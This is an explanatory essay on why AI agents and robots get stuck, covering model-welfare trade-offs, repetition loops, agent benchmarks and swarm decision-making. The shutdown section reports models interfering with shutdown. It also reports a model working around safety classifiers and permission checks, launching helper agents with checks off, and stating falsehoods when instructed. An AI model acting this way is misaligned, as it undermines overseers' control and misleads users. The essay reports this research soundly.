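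An average flip rate can hide a few near-ties. A rate of 8% could mean that a model is slightly inconsistent on every question, splitting 92 to 8, or that it has firm preferences on 84% of the questions, giving the same answer every time, and splits evenly on the other 16%. Because the wording also changed, some flips may have been responses to a particular phrase.

The rate depended on the prompt's wording. The 83% comes from a prompt that began by introducing the questioner as a member of Anthropic's model welfare team. Without that introduction, Anthropic reports, the figure fell to 59%. A third version included a warning that training might have led the model to undervalue its own welfare. The card gives 83% for this version and 91% for the one with the team, which contradicts its main result. The two numbers are probably swapped, because the other models' rates rise from the plain question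 to the version with the team to the one with the warning, from 47% to 80% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and from 40% to 45% to 57% for Sonnet 4.6. If so, Mythos Preview's rates were 59%, 83% and 91%. Mentioning the welfare team changes neither option, so if the model chose by a fixed sum over the two outcomes, its rate would not have changed.

The amounts at stake also matter, as Anthropic found when it varied the size of the harm in tests of Mythos 5. When the measure applied only to the copy answering, the model chose it over preventing one person's ruined day in 4% of cases. When the measure applied to all copies and the harm was thousands of ruined days a year, the model chose it in 21% of cases. For more serious harms, the rate fell to nearly zero. If the model strictly ranked harmlessness first, all of these rates would have been zero.

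### What the choices were about

Models often justify choosing a welfare measure over helpfulness by arguing that it would help users, which accounts for much of the apparent conflict between the two. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 argued this in 73% of the responses in which it chose a welfare measure. With all such responses removed, the rate at which it chose "input into deployment" fell from 74% to 7%, and the rate at which it chose to learn whether its advice had helped fell from 65% to zero. After the same filtering, the share of trades in which Mythos 5.1 chose welfare measures over helpfulness fell from 25% to 13%. For Opus 5, which chose them most often, it fell from 41% to 26%.

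The filter is crude because it removes responses that expressed concern for both the model and the user, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its choice. Still, a model that picks a measure because it expects users to benefit is not giving up helpfulness to serve its own interests.

Under the older prompts, Opus 5 found another way to avoid the conflict. It reasoned that it would refuse harmful requests anyway, so it could take the welfare measure and still prevent the harm. Lewin's children also tried to have both things if they could. Anthropic rewrote the prompts for all models to rule out this option, so the percentages for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

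All of these are stated choices, which can differ from what a model does. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, ran 259 interviews and a set of automated tests on two unfinished versions of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's summary, the model was largely consistent about which tasks it liked, but among harmless tasks its reports only weakly predicted which ones it would pick. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

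Eleos also found behavior that looks more like an instruction suppressing a drive. Mythos Preview wrote "corporate positivity-speak" without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It did not treat other mundane tasks this way. Weakening the instruction was enough to switch the model from doing a task to declining it, and it did not stall under either instruction.

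Long runs are a harder test because a model has to keep serving several needs instead of choosing once. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues had language models keep simulated needs near a target or balance several objectives over many steps. The models often did well at first, but some then began to increase one objective without limit and neglect the rest, and they usually did not recover. This failure is the opposite of dithering, because these models stopped alternating between objectives, as if only one drive remained.

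### Obedience, shutdown and conflicting instructions

The conflict closest to Speedy's is between an order to stop and whatever keeps the model going. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, tested this by giving models simple tasks in an environment that was due to shut them down partway through. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, in up to 97% of runs in one set-up, and some did so even when instructed not to. The rate depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt asked the model to allow shutdown, where the request appeared in the prompt, and whether the wording suggested that the model's own survival was at stake.

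A rate like this describes differences between runs. It counts whether the model interfered in each run, not whether it hesitated first. The results do show that a change of wording can move a model from mostly complying to mostly resisting, with mixed outcomes in between.

The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, or because it would have stopped them from finishing their task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the second explanation in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they clearly told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that those models had been given two conflicting instructions and had guessed wrongly which came first. Ambiguity doesn't explain every case, since Schlatter and his colleagues still saw some interference under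 explicit instructions.

Self-preservation also plays a small part in Anthropic's more recent results. Continued service alongside its successors was among the lowest-ranked welfare measures for Mythos 5. The model chose welfare measures in 27% of cases when Anthropic offered them to another copy of it, compared with 19% for itself. It was 3.5 times as willing to let another copy end an abusive conversation. A model with a strong drive to protect itself would probably favor itself.

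Mythos 5.1 said in interviews that it would accept being paused or modified, and would accept retirement if Anthropic preserved its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It objected to deleting them where keeping them was feasible. The model often warned that training might have shaped these answers, but Anthropic also monitored what it did in internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. As far as Anthropic could tell, it did this to finish the user's task and not for any goal of its own, so the drive competing with the safeguards was the drive to do what the user asked.

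Models also tend to choose one instruction when two simply conflict. *Control Illusion*, a 2025 study by Yilin Geng and colleagues, gave six models pairs of incompatible formatting instructions and marked one in each pair as having priority. The models often failed to follow the priority, and they favoured certain kinds of instruction regardless of which one had it.

Honesty can conflict with instructions too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) asked it to. It did so mostly when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. In these cases honesty behaved like a weighted drive that the instruction could outweigh, and the model made the false statement instead of getting stuck.

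### The case for calling these competing drives

The evidence in favour comes from choices that shift with the amounts involved. Mythos 5 sacrificed less for its own welfare as the harm to people grew, and Mythos Preview dropped work it disliked once nobody needed it. Its preferences also differ from its idea of being helpful. When Anthropic had it rank 3,600 tasks under several wordings, most of the rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89, but its rankings of the tasks it preferred and the tasks it considered most helpful had a correlation of only 0.48. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, likewise found that large models' separate choices are consistent enough to fit a single scale of value, and more so in larger models.

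However, a consistent scale of value doesn't have to come from adding up drives. A person who has memorised a price list can rank everything in a shop by price without weighing one drive against another. Fixed weights also wouldn't explain why introducing the welfare team moved Mythos Preview's answers by 24 percentage points. The shift could be explained by saying that the introduction changed the weights, but if any change of wording can change them, the theory no longer predicts much.

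Measuring conflict in a model's conversations doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic scores its models for "internal conflict", meaning signs of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor in about 2,400 simulated investigations, yet Anthropic observed answer thrashing in both models. The score is based on what another model detects in the text of an interaction, so it can miss a conflict that appears only in training. A psychiatrist who spent about 20 hours with an early version of Mythos Preview found conflicts over authenticity and dependence but, Anthropic reports, no "oscillating or intense disruptions". This evidence is limited because it comes from one clinician using methods developed for people.

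Answer thrashing is the weakest candidate for competing drives, although it looks the most like an inner struggle. A wrong label explains the triangle case, and memorised sequences explain the variable-name case. A designer might try to reweight two competing drives, but giving correctness more weight would not help much when the answer key marks 48 as correct.

The trade-off results are more compatible with the model having drives, but a stricter test is possible. Suppose a model accepts one welfare measure at a cost of one hour of a user's time but refuses it at three, and accepts a second measure at two hours but refuses it at five. If it adds up independent values, it should accept both measures together at three hours and refuse them at eight. The answers of a model that only recognises familiar kinds of question would not necessarily add up this way. Anthropic's tests set one measure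 against one alternative at a time, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

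## Repetition loops in language-model reasoning and agents

A language model can get stuck repeating itself even when it has only one aim. It may restate the same fact until it reaches its length limit, or run the same search ten times and get the same result. The transcript can look like indecision between competing aims.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often open models that reason at length before answering get stuck in loops. They used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, and counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. They chose this strict definition because when they tried strings of 10 tokens appearing 10 times, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long expression that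 the model needed several times in its working.

The rate depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable token. At temperature 0 it always takes that token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens with exactly the probabilities it has computed. All the models looped at low temperature. These are some of the rates at temperature 0:

| Model | Responses that loop |
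|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| The same, 7 billion | 49% |
| The same, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap between the student's 30% and the teacher's 4% suggests that the student learned something incorrectly.

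Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, wrote that they would present it in plain text, and then repeated that statement indefinitely.

### An easy step back beats a hard step forward

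Suppose that at one point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate the problem with probability 0.3. A student that learned these probabilities perfectly would always take the right step at temperature 0. But if the student can't distinguish the right step from four others that look equally plausible, training leads it to split the 0.7 evenly among the five, giving each 0.14. Restating the problem is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, so at temperature 0 the student restates the problem instead.

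The student therefore goes back, arrives at the same point, and goes back again. It isn't undecided, because going back always scores higher than any step forward (0.3 against 0.14). Confusing the right step with just two others would be enough to cause the loop, since each of the three would get 0.23. With only one other, each would get 0.35 and the student would still move forward.

This calculation assumes a student that uses only its current position, but a language model uses everything it has written so far. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a small model on a path-finding task in which a start point leads to a junction with five paths, only one of which reaches the goal. In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, but choosing the right path at the junction is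 hard.

At temperature 0, the trained model often moved back and forth between the start and the junction. Some runs escaped this loop, but the model reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When Pipis and colleagues shortened the paths, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

Something similar seems to happen in real reasoning. In one contest problem, twelve letters are grouped into six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the last word in alphabetical order contains G. The smaller OpenThinker3 counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the transcript where the final loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there, 50 times each at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5,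 as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. The teacher could make progress from the same text, so neither the problem nor the preceding reasoning made the loop unavoidable.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with a return to the start after a dead end. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2, but a real model makes small errors and might give 0.25 to one path and 0.15 to another.

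These errors tend to persist between visits to the junction. If they changed at random, a model at temperature 0 would still try different paths. The model's first choice was the same on consecutive visits in 80% of cases, compared with about 20% if the errors were independent. Its second choice stayed the same in 60% of cases. Since a model at temperature 0 never takes its second choice, copying its own earlier moves can't fully explain the persistence. On average, the model went down its most-visited path almost 12 times, and it found the goal in 44% of cases.

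Pipis and colleagues removed these loops by changing the training examples. Once a path had been tried in an example, they lowered the probability of trying it again by 0.1 and divided that 0.1 among the untried paths. A model trained this way never repeated a path at temperature 0 and always reached the goal.

The smaller OpenThinker3 made this kind of error on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It reasoned correctly for a while, then made a mistake which implied that the last digit had to be 0, although the problem allows only the digits 1 to 8. It noticed the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, then repeated this about five more times. It was restarting a single approach each time, though someone skimming the transcript might think it was alternating between two.

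Repetition also reinforces itself. Pipis and colleagues found that a model's probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, but that the model gives the next repetition a higher and higher probability as the loop continues. They produced this effect in the path-finding task by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. That was too few to change the model's early choices noticeably, but after the model had gone round the loop a few times, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1. Ordinary training text may have the same effect, because some of it repeats the same passage many times.

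### Why a higher temperature helps only partly

Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the student at the hard step, with 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each of five ways forward, this gives:

| Temperature | Goes back | Takes any step forward | Takes the right step |
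|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 14% |

A higher temperature gets the student moving, but only one in five of its forward steps is correct, because it still can't distinguish the correct step from the others. Pipis and colleagues found the same limit in a version of the path-finding task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong paths. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal 72% of the time and averaged 67 steps, whereas a perfect student would nearly always reach it, in about 25 steps.

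Raising the temperature worked much better on the small, persistent errors. The model then found the goal about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 it took no more steps than its training examples. So a higher temperature is a reasonable remedy when the learned probabilities are nearly right.

It doesn't prevent every loop, either. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) studies loops at a temperature of 0.7, using prompts that ask for lists such as the noble gases or the US presidents. The loops arise mainly while the model is reasoning, before it answers.

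### Agents that retrace their steps

An agent that uses a language model to choose actions can also repeat its actions. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, had models play a game in which the player starts on one Wikipedia page and tries to reach another by clicking links, with a limit of 30 clicks. At each step, the model receives the available links, the target and a list of the pages it has visited. The shortest route takes three or four clicks in easy games, five or six in medium ones, and seven or eight in hard ones.

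A game counts as looping if the model visits any page more than once, even if it only backtracks from a single wrong turn. The recovery rate is the share of looping games that the model still wins.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 | 86% | 10% |
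| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

The paper also gives Opus 4.5's recovery rate on hard games as 1%, but only the higher figure fits the model's overall success rate of 18%. The model avoided loops in only 8% of hard games, so even winning all of those would not account for that success rate. Stronger models have since replaced both Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5.

In one hard game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, a village in northern India. From the page for Rewari, the main town of the district, it clicked on Bawal, the subdistrict, predicting that the page would list villages. Bawal's page didn't link to Rojhuwas, so the model clicked on Rewari, again predicting a list. Apart from a few detours, it alternated between the two pages until it ran out of clicks.

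The model had one goal throughout, and it alternated because each page looked like the best link from the other, though on a map of the game this would look like oscillation around a balance point. Every prompt listed the pages it had visited, so it had not lost track of where it had been. Ziomek and colleagues read a sample of games played by Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5, and in nearly all the loops the model's reasoning mentioned the repetition, but the model often kept alternating anyway.

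Across models, success fell by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point of looping. This doesn't show how many losses the loops caused, because a long route makes both a wrong turn and a defeat more likely.

Other agents repeat a step because they no longer have a record of it. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks often replace their older steps with a summary. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that require many calls to software tools. They counted a loop whenever the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. The agent looped in 29% of tasks with its full history and in 57% with summaries.

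To test whether the missing record caused the repetition, the researchers took 300 points at which the agent was about to act and made two versions of the history before each one. One version kept the agent's latest call and its result, and the other left them out. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

This is strong evidence that missing memory causes immediate repeats, but missing memory can't explain the 29% of tasks in which the agent looped with its full history. Even with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its input in a quarter of runs. Summaries that listed every past call barely helped, and the agent still looped in 52% to 63% of runs.

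Unchanging feedback may also keep a loop going. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested models on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Some parts move only when others are in the right position, and the model has to work out these dependencies. If it tries a part that won't move, the puzzle looks the same afterwards, so the model gets no new reason to try something else.

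In simulation, GPT-4o solved 7 of 30 trials when it received accurate reports of what each action had done. When the simulator reported the opposite result 40% of the time, the model solved about 20 of 30. False reports couldn't have given it more information about the puzzle, so they probably helped by disrupting its repetitive behavior. Repeated sequences of three or more actions appeared in about 80% of trials with accurate reports, and about a quarter less often at the best noise level. However, this only shows a correlation between fewer loops and more successes. Zenkri and Brock also note that the models they tested are no longer state of the art.

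Models from 2024 and 2025 had similar trouble in *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which gave them a history that already contained repeated actions and asked for the next step. A judging model found that the step ignored or contradicted the history in 34.5% of cases for GPT-4o and 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. Each test covered a single step, so these figures don't measure how often the models get stuck in loops.

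### Programs with no effective stopping rule

A loop can continue because the program around the model never ends it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this fault in the code of 6,549 agent projects. Its tool traces every route by which a program can return to an earlier step, then checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of attempts, covers the whole route. The tool flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects.

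The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. One program prompts a model for a plan and prompts it again whenever it can't read the reply. If the model returns a readable plan nine times out of ten, the program needs more than five attempts only once in 100,000 requests, so its developer may never notice a problem. But if an unusual request makes the model produce an unreadable plan every time, the program will keep retrying, and running up charges, until someone shuts it down.

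Another 16 cases involved tool calls. In one project, the program calls the model again each time the model requests a web search, and adds each exchange to the model's next input. The loop ends only when the model stops requesting searches. A further 14 cases were conversations between several agents with no limit on the number of turns.

Limiting an inner agent to ten turns doesn't limit the total number of turns if an outer program can restart the agent any number of times.

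The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those examined. Hou and colleagues found the faults by analysing code, so the figure doesn't measure how often these programs loop without stopping when they run. Their tool may also have missed some cases.

### Detecting a loop and handing over

Software can detect many loops by comparing each new action with earlier ones. The simplest response is to block the repeat. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, returning the earlier result instead of running the repeated call. The agent still attempted a repeat in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the block.

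Training the model on its own loops worked much better. The training used each repeated call as a bad example and the first later action that broke the loop as a good one. The share of tasks with loops fell from 57% to 6%, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to less than 5. But the share of tasks the agent completed barely rose, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Most of the loops had apparently occurred on tasks that this small model would have failed anyway. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the same method raised success from 38% to 45%.

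Another response is to let a different model take over temporarily. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, did this for Jev, a fast decision model that scores a list of possible actions without writing out its reasoning. Their system, LoopRoute, counts how often Jev has taken each action in each observed state. When Jev selects the same action in the same state for a third time, LoopRoute blocks it and lets a language model choose up to two actions before returning control to Jev.

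In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. The language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task six steps later. Without help, Jev had not finished by the 100-step limit.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on three sets of text-based tasks. The last two columns average the results for seven language models:

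| Tasks | Jev alone | Jev with repeats blocked (better of two methods) | Jev with hand-over | Language model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 78% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Finding and fetching an object | 39% | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| Cooking | 54% | 66% | 84% | 94% |

Depending on the tasks, handing over cost 31% to 71% less than using the language model throughout.

Blocking repeated actions prevented almost all of them, but Jev still failed 38% of the fetching tasks. An agent that can't repeat a useless action may choose a different useless action. The timing of the help also mattered. When Yu and colleagues called in a language model at random moments, for about as many actions in total as with LoopRoute, success on the fetching tasks was 74%, compared with 99% for LoopRoute.

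A loop detector can't help when a single mistake loses a game before any repetition occurs. In the cooking tasks, GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it made every decision but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. In all 17 defeats, Jev had done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient.

Detectors can also raise false alarms, since an agent may have good reason to repeat an action, such as scrolling down a long page or waiting for a download. The computer-operating agent in *CANDID* (2026) therefore uses two checks. A fixed rule looks for a repeating pattern, and a model then judges whether the agent has stopped making progress. If it has, the system blocks the repeated action. While the agent is recovering, the system also stops it from declaring the task finished, so that it can't escape the loop by giving up.

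### Telling the causes apart

A transcript is poor evidence of why a model is looping. Phrases such as "wait, let me check again" could accompany a conflict between two aims, a persistent error or, as in answer thrashing, a memorised answer that keeps interrupting the reasoning. Changing one thing at the point where the loop began and rerunning the model many times from there is more informative.

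| Possible cause | What to try | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing aims | Remove one aim, or make it weaker or stronger | The loop disappears or changes with the strength of the aim |
| Learning error | Let a stronger model continue from the same text | The stronger model makes progress with the same aims and information |
| Missing memory | Restore the record of earlier steps | Repeats become much rarer |
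| Missing stopping rule | Check the code for a limit that covers the whole loop | There is no limit, or only the model can trigger the exit |

A loop may have more than one of these causes. A missing stopping rule explains why a program keeps retrying, but not why each attempt fails. Adding a limit doesn't identify the cause, because it ends every kind of loop.

Raising the temperature isn't a good test either, because it can end a loop caused by a learning error or one caused by a near-tie between two aims. Even a stronger model's success is ambiguous when there are two aims, because that model may be better at reconciling them. But Gemini 3 had only one aim when it looped between Rewari and Bawal. It also had a list of its earlier pages and a limit of 30 clicks, so a learning error is the most likely explanation.

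Removing an instruction to test whether competing aims cause looping also makes the task shorter and simpler, so the test needs a control. Suppose a coding agent is told to make a failing test pass and to leave a certain file alone, and it loops in 40 of 100 runs. Without the instruction about the file, it loops in 5. The researcher needs a third condition that replaces that instruction with an equally long one that doesn't interfere with the task, such as leaving an unrelated file alone. If the agent then loops in about 5 runs, the conflict between the aims explains the difference. If it still loops in about 40, the extra instruction is confusing it even without a conflict. The researcher can then vary how strongly the prompt protects the file. An agent caught in a near-tie should loop most at some middle strength, because it would readily edit a weakly protected file and promptly report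 that it can't finish the job if the protection were strong.

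## Noise, mutual inhibition and strict priority as ways out

A remedy that frees one stuck agent may not free another, because agents get stuck in different ways, as three earlier examples show. An agent midway between two goals, each of which pulls harder as the agent gets closer, is in an unstable tie. A robot at the back wall of a U-shaped obstacle is in a local minimum, because the goal beyond the wall scores better but every route to it first leads through worse scores. An agent that halts 10 metres from a danger, because its summed score includes nothing for finishing the errand, is already in the state that scores best.

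### Noise

Random pushes quickly free an agent from an unstable tie, because even a weak push gives one option a lead that grows by itself.

In a local minimum, every push away from the lowest point meets a pull back. To get out, the robot needs a run of pushes that happen to go the same way, and the higher it has to climb, the rarer such runs are. The height of the climb is called the barrier. If the noise is measured in the same units, as the height to which random pushes typically lift the robot, the expected escape time grows roughly as

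time = e^(barrier/noise)

One unit of time is about how long the robot takes to settle after a small disturbance, though the exact figure also depends on the shape of the landscape.

For the robot in the U, the barrier is about 12.5, the difference between its cost at the back wall and the lowest cost in the opening. With only a flat back wall, it would be about 2.5. With a noise level of 1.25, the formula gives:

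| Obstacle | Barrier | Barrier ÷ noise | Expected escape time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wall | 2.5 | 2 | about 7 units |
| U | 12.5 | 10 | about 22,000 units |

If a unit is one second, the robot leaves the flat wall in seconds and the U in about six hours.

Doubling the noise cuts the time in the U to about 150 units. But the noise keeps shaking the robot after it arrives, and with this goal's pull the robot would typically be more than 2 metres off target. Designers can switch the noise off on arrival, or they can start with strong noise and gradually reduce it, a method called simulated annealing. If they reduce it too fast, the robot stays in whatever dip it is in.

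Noise doesn't help the agent that halts 10 metres from the danger. Stronger noise would make it wander farther from that point, but nothing would keep it there.

### Virtual hills

A robot can also leave a trap deliberately instead of waiting for random pushes to free it. In *Real-Time Path Planning in Unknown Environments Using a Virtual Hill*, Park, Lee and Son (2005) treat a robot as trapped if it has moved less than a small fixed distance over a set time. The robot then ignores the goal's pull and acts as if there were a hill at the obstacle that trapped it. The hill exerts a constant force along the obstacle's outline and a pull towards the obstacle that gets stronger with distance, which keeps the robot from straying.

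This combination can't produce a new balance point. The obstacle's push and the hill's pull both act at right angles to the outline, so neither can cancel the force along it. In the U, if the hill pulled with a strength equal to the distance in metres, the robot would stay about 0.7 metres from the wall as it moved along the back, down one side and out through the opening. The direction depends on the positions of the goal and the robot. If the goal is directly behind the wall, the method uses a fixed default, so the robot doesn't get stuck choosing between left and right.

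In tests, a robot that had no map and could detect obstacles up to 1.5 metres away escaped from a closed aisle where it had been trapped when using the ordinary method. It also reached its goal in several other layouts. Park and colleagues set the strengths of the forces by trial and error.

Their proof shows that the robot won't stand still, but it could still go round in circles, and they give no test for when it has escaped. If the hill disappeared while the robot was still inside the U, the goal's pull would take it back to the same spot. The test for being trapped can also give a false alarm, for example when a robot is waiting for a lift. An agent that halts 10 metres from a danger would return to that distance as soon as the hill was gone, much as Speedy did when the gas from the engineers' acid cleared.

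### Stop signals in honeybee swarms

Under mutual inhibition, each option suppresses the others in proportion to its own strength. An option with a small lead suppresses the other more than the other suppresses it, so the lead grows. If the inhibition is strong enough, a previously stable balance between the options becomes unstable.

The best-known example comes from honeybees. When a swarm leaves its hive, several hundred scouts look for a new nest site. A scout that finds one performs a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to it. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied a signal that works against the dance, in which one scout butts another with her head and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. A dancer usually ignores a single signal, but several make her more likely to stop.

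To find out who signals to whom, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and offered each two identical boxes. They marked the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow. While a swarm was choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. While it was preparing to fly after the choice, they received 185 from the other colour and 210 from their own, about what would be expected from the numbers of marked scouts. In two more swarms with only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% with two boxes.

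These counts are good evidence that scouts target their rivals. The claim that a swarm would deadlock without the signals rests on mathematical models, because nobody prevented the bees from signalling. In the models, the swarm stayed split between equal sites if scouts switched directly from one site to the other, with a little loss of commitment over time, or if they signalled to every dancer they met. When they signalled only to rivals, the split became unstable above a critical strength of signalling, and the swarm settled on one site at random.

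### Waiting for something better

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed how this critical strength depends on the quality of the sites. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, U the uncommitted share, v the value of each site and σ the strength of the stop signal. Then

rate of change of A = v × U − A/v + v × U × A − σ × A × B

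The terms stand for scouts that find the site themselves, scouts that lose interest, scouts recruited by dancers, and scouts stopped by rivals. The equation for B is the same with A and B swapped.

The last term is identical in both equations, so the signals remove equal numbers from the two groups. That is a larger share of the smaller group. It also returns scouts to the uncommitted pool, from which the larger group recruits more. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the lead of one site grows at a rate of v × U − 1/v. The balance is therefore unstable when U exceeds 1/v², which happens when σ exceeds

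4v³ / (v² − 1)²

for sites with a value above 1. With a stop-signal strength of 4, the outcomes are:

| Value of each site | Strength needed to break the deadlock | Final split of scouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.6 | A third for each site, a third uncommitted |
| 2 | 3.6 | 50% and 25%, with 25% uncommitted |
| 3 | 1.7 | 78% and 11%, with 11% uncommitted |

A swarm thus keeps waiting when its two sites are equally poor and picks one when they are equally good. (One sentence in the paper's introduction states the reverse, but the analysis agrees with the table.) The swarm counts as having decided only when one group reaches a quorum, so with a quorum of 60%, it would still be undecided between the sites worth 2.

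Waiting is useful because the uncommitted scouts can keep searching. In one simulation, the deadlock over two poor sites lasted until scouts found a better one, which the swarm then chose. But a swarm lives on the honey its bees carried from the old hive, so it can't wait forever. Pais and colleagues suggest that the swarm could gradually strengthen its stop signals. In the example, raising the signal strength above 8.6 would force a choice between the sites worth 1.5.

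When the sites differ in quality, a swarm with inhibition above a certain strength can settle on the worse site if it happens to start with more scouts there, because they suppress the scouts from the better one. With weaker inhibition, the better site would be the only stable outcome.

### Inhibition in robots

*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for small robots choosing between two options, represented by red and blue floor tiles. Under direct switching, a robot adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. Under cross-inhibition, a robot that hears an opposing opinion becomes undecided and stops broadcasting. Only undecided robots adopt a neighbour's opinion.

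If the options are equally good, direct switching moves as many robots from red to blue as from blue to red, so any outside influence can hold the group at a split. Suppose one update in ten ignores the neighbours and copies the floor, which is half red and half blue. A group that is 70% red falls to about 68% in the next round and keeps drifting towards an even split. Cross-inhibition gives the larger group an advantage that can outweigh this drift. Zakir and colleagues found that cross-inhibition produced faster and more cohesive decisions across a wide range of such influences, including stubborn robots and corrupted messages. Results from 24 experiments with 50 real robots closely matched the trends their models predicted.

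A single robot can use the same equations to manage its own drives. In *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations*, Reverdy and Koditschek (2017) simulated a robot that has to keep visiting two places. The robot moves according to the weighted sum of the pulls from the two places. If the weights were fixed and equal, and the penalty for each place were half the squared distance to it, a robot with places 1 metre to its left and right would stay in the middle. The sum of the two penalties is lowest there, at 1, compared with 2 at either place.

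Reverdy and Koditschek used the bee equations to set the weights. The urgency of each visit grows with the robot's distance from the place, and each visit's weight suppresses the other's. When urgency affects the weights strongly enough, one visit's weight dominates and the robot goes to that place. The other visit then becomes more urgent, so the robot reaches each place in turn. When the effect is too weak, the robot stays deadlocked. They proved this for limiting cases and relied on simulations for the rest, with a robot modeled as a single point in open space.

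Mutual inhibition can therefore free an agent stuck in the state that scores best on a fixed sum of its drives, because it changes the sum. This works well between two goals, since the agent pursues each in turn. When the conflict is between obeying an order and avoiding a danger, one drive would suppress the other, and the agent would either abandon the errand or walk into the danger. In the U-shaped obstacle, suppressing the wall's repulsion would drive the robot into the wall.

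Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2020), in *Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics with Tunable Sensitivity*, developed a more general model of how groups form opinions, in which the effect of incoming information levels off as it accumulates. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) applies this kind of model to a robot that meets a person head-on. The robot's preference is positive for one side, negative for the other and zero when it has none. Near zero, the preference changes at a rate of

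α × attention − d

per unit of preference, where d is how fast it fades and α is how strongly it reinforces itself. If both are 1 per second, a slight preference fades when attention is 0.5 but doubles about every third of a second when attention is 3. The robot pays more attention as the person gets closer, so the deadlock becomes unstable before they meet.

By Leslie Lamport's argument about near-ties, even an unstable deadlock can last too long, and here the robot has to decide before the approaching person reaches it. *AVOCADO* (2024) points out that earlier navigation methods of this kind avoid deadlock but don't guarantee that the robot avoids a collision. It uses an opinion model only to estimate how cooperative the other party is, and leaves collision avoidance to a separate program.

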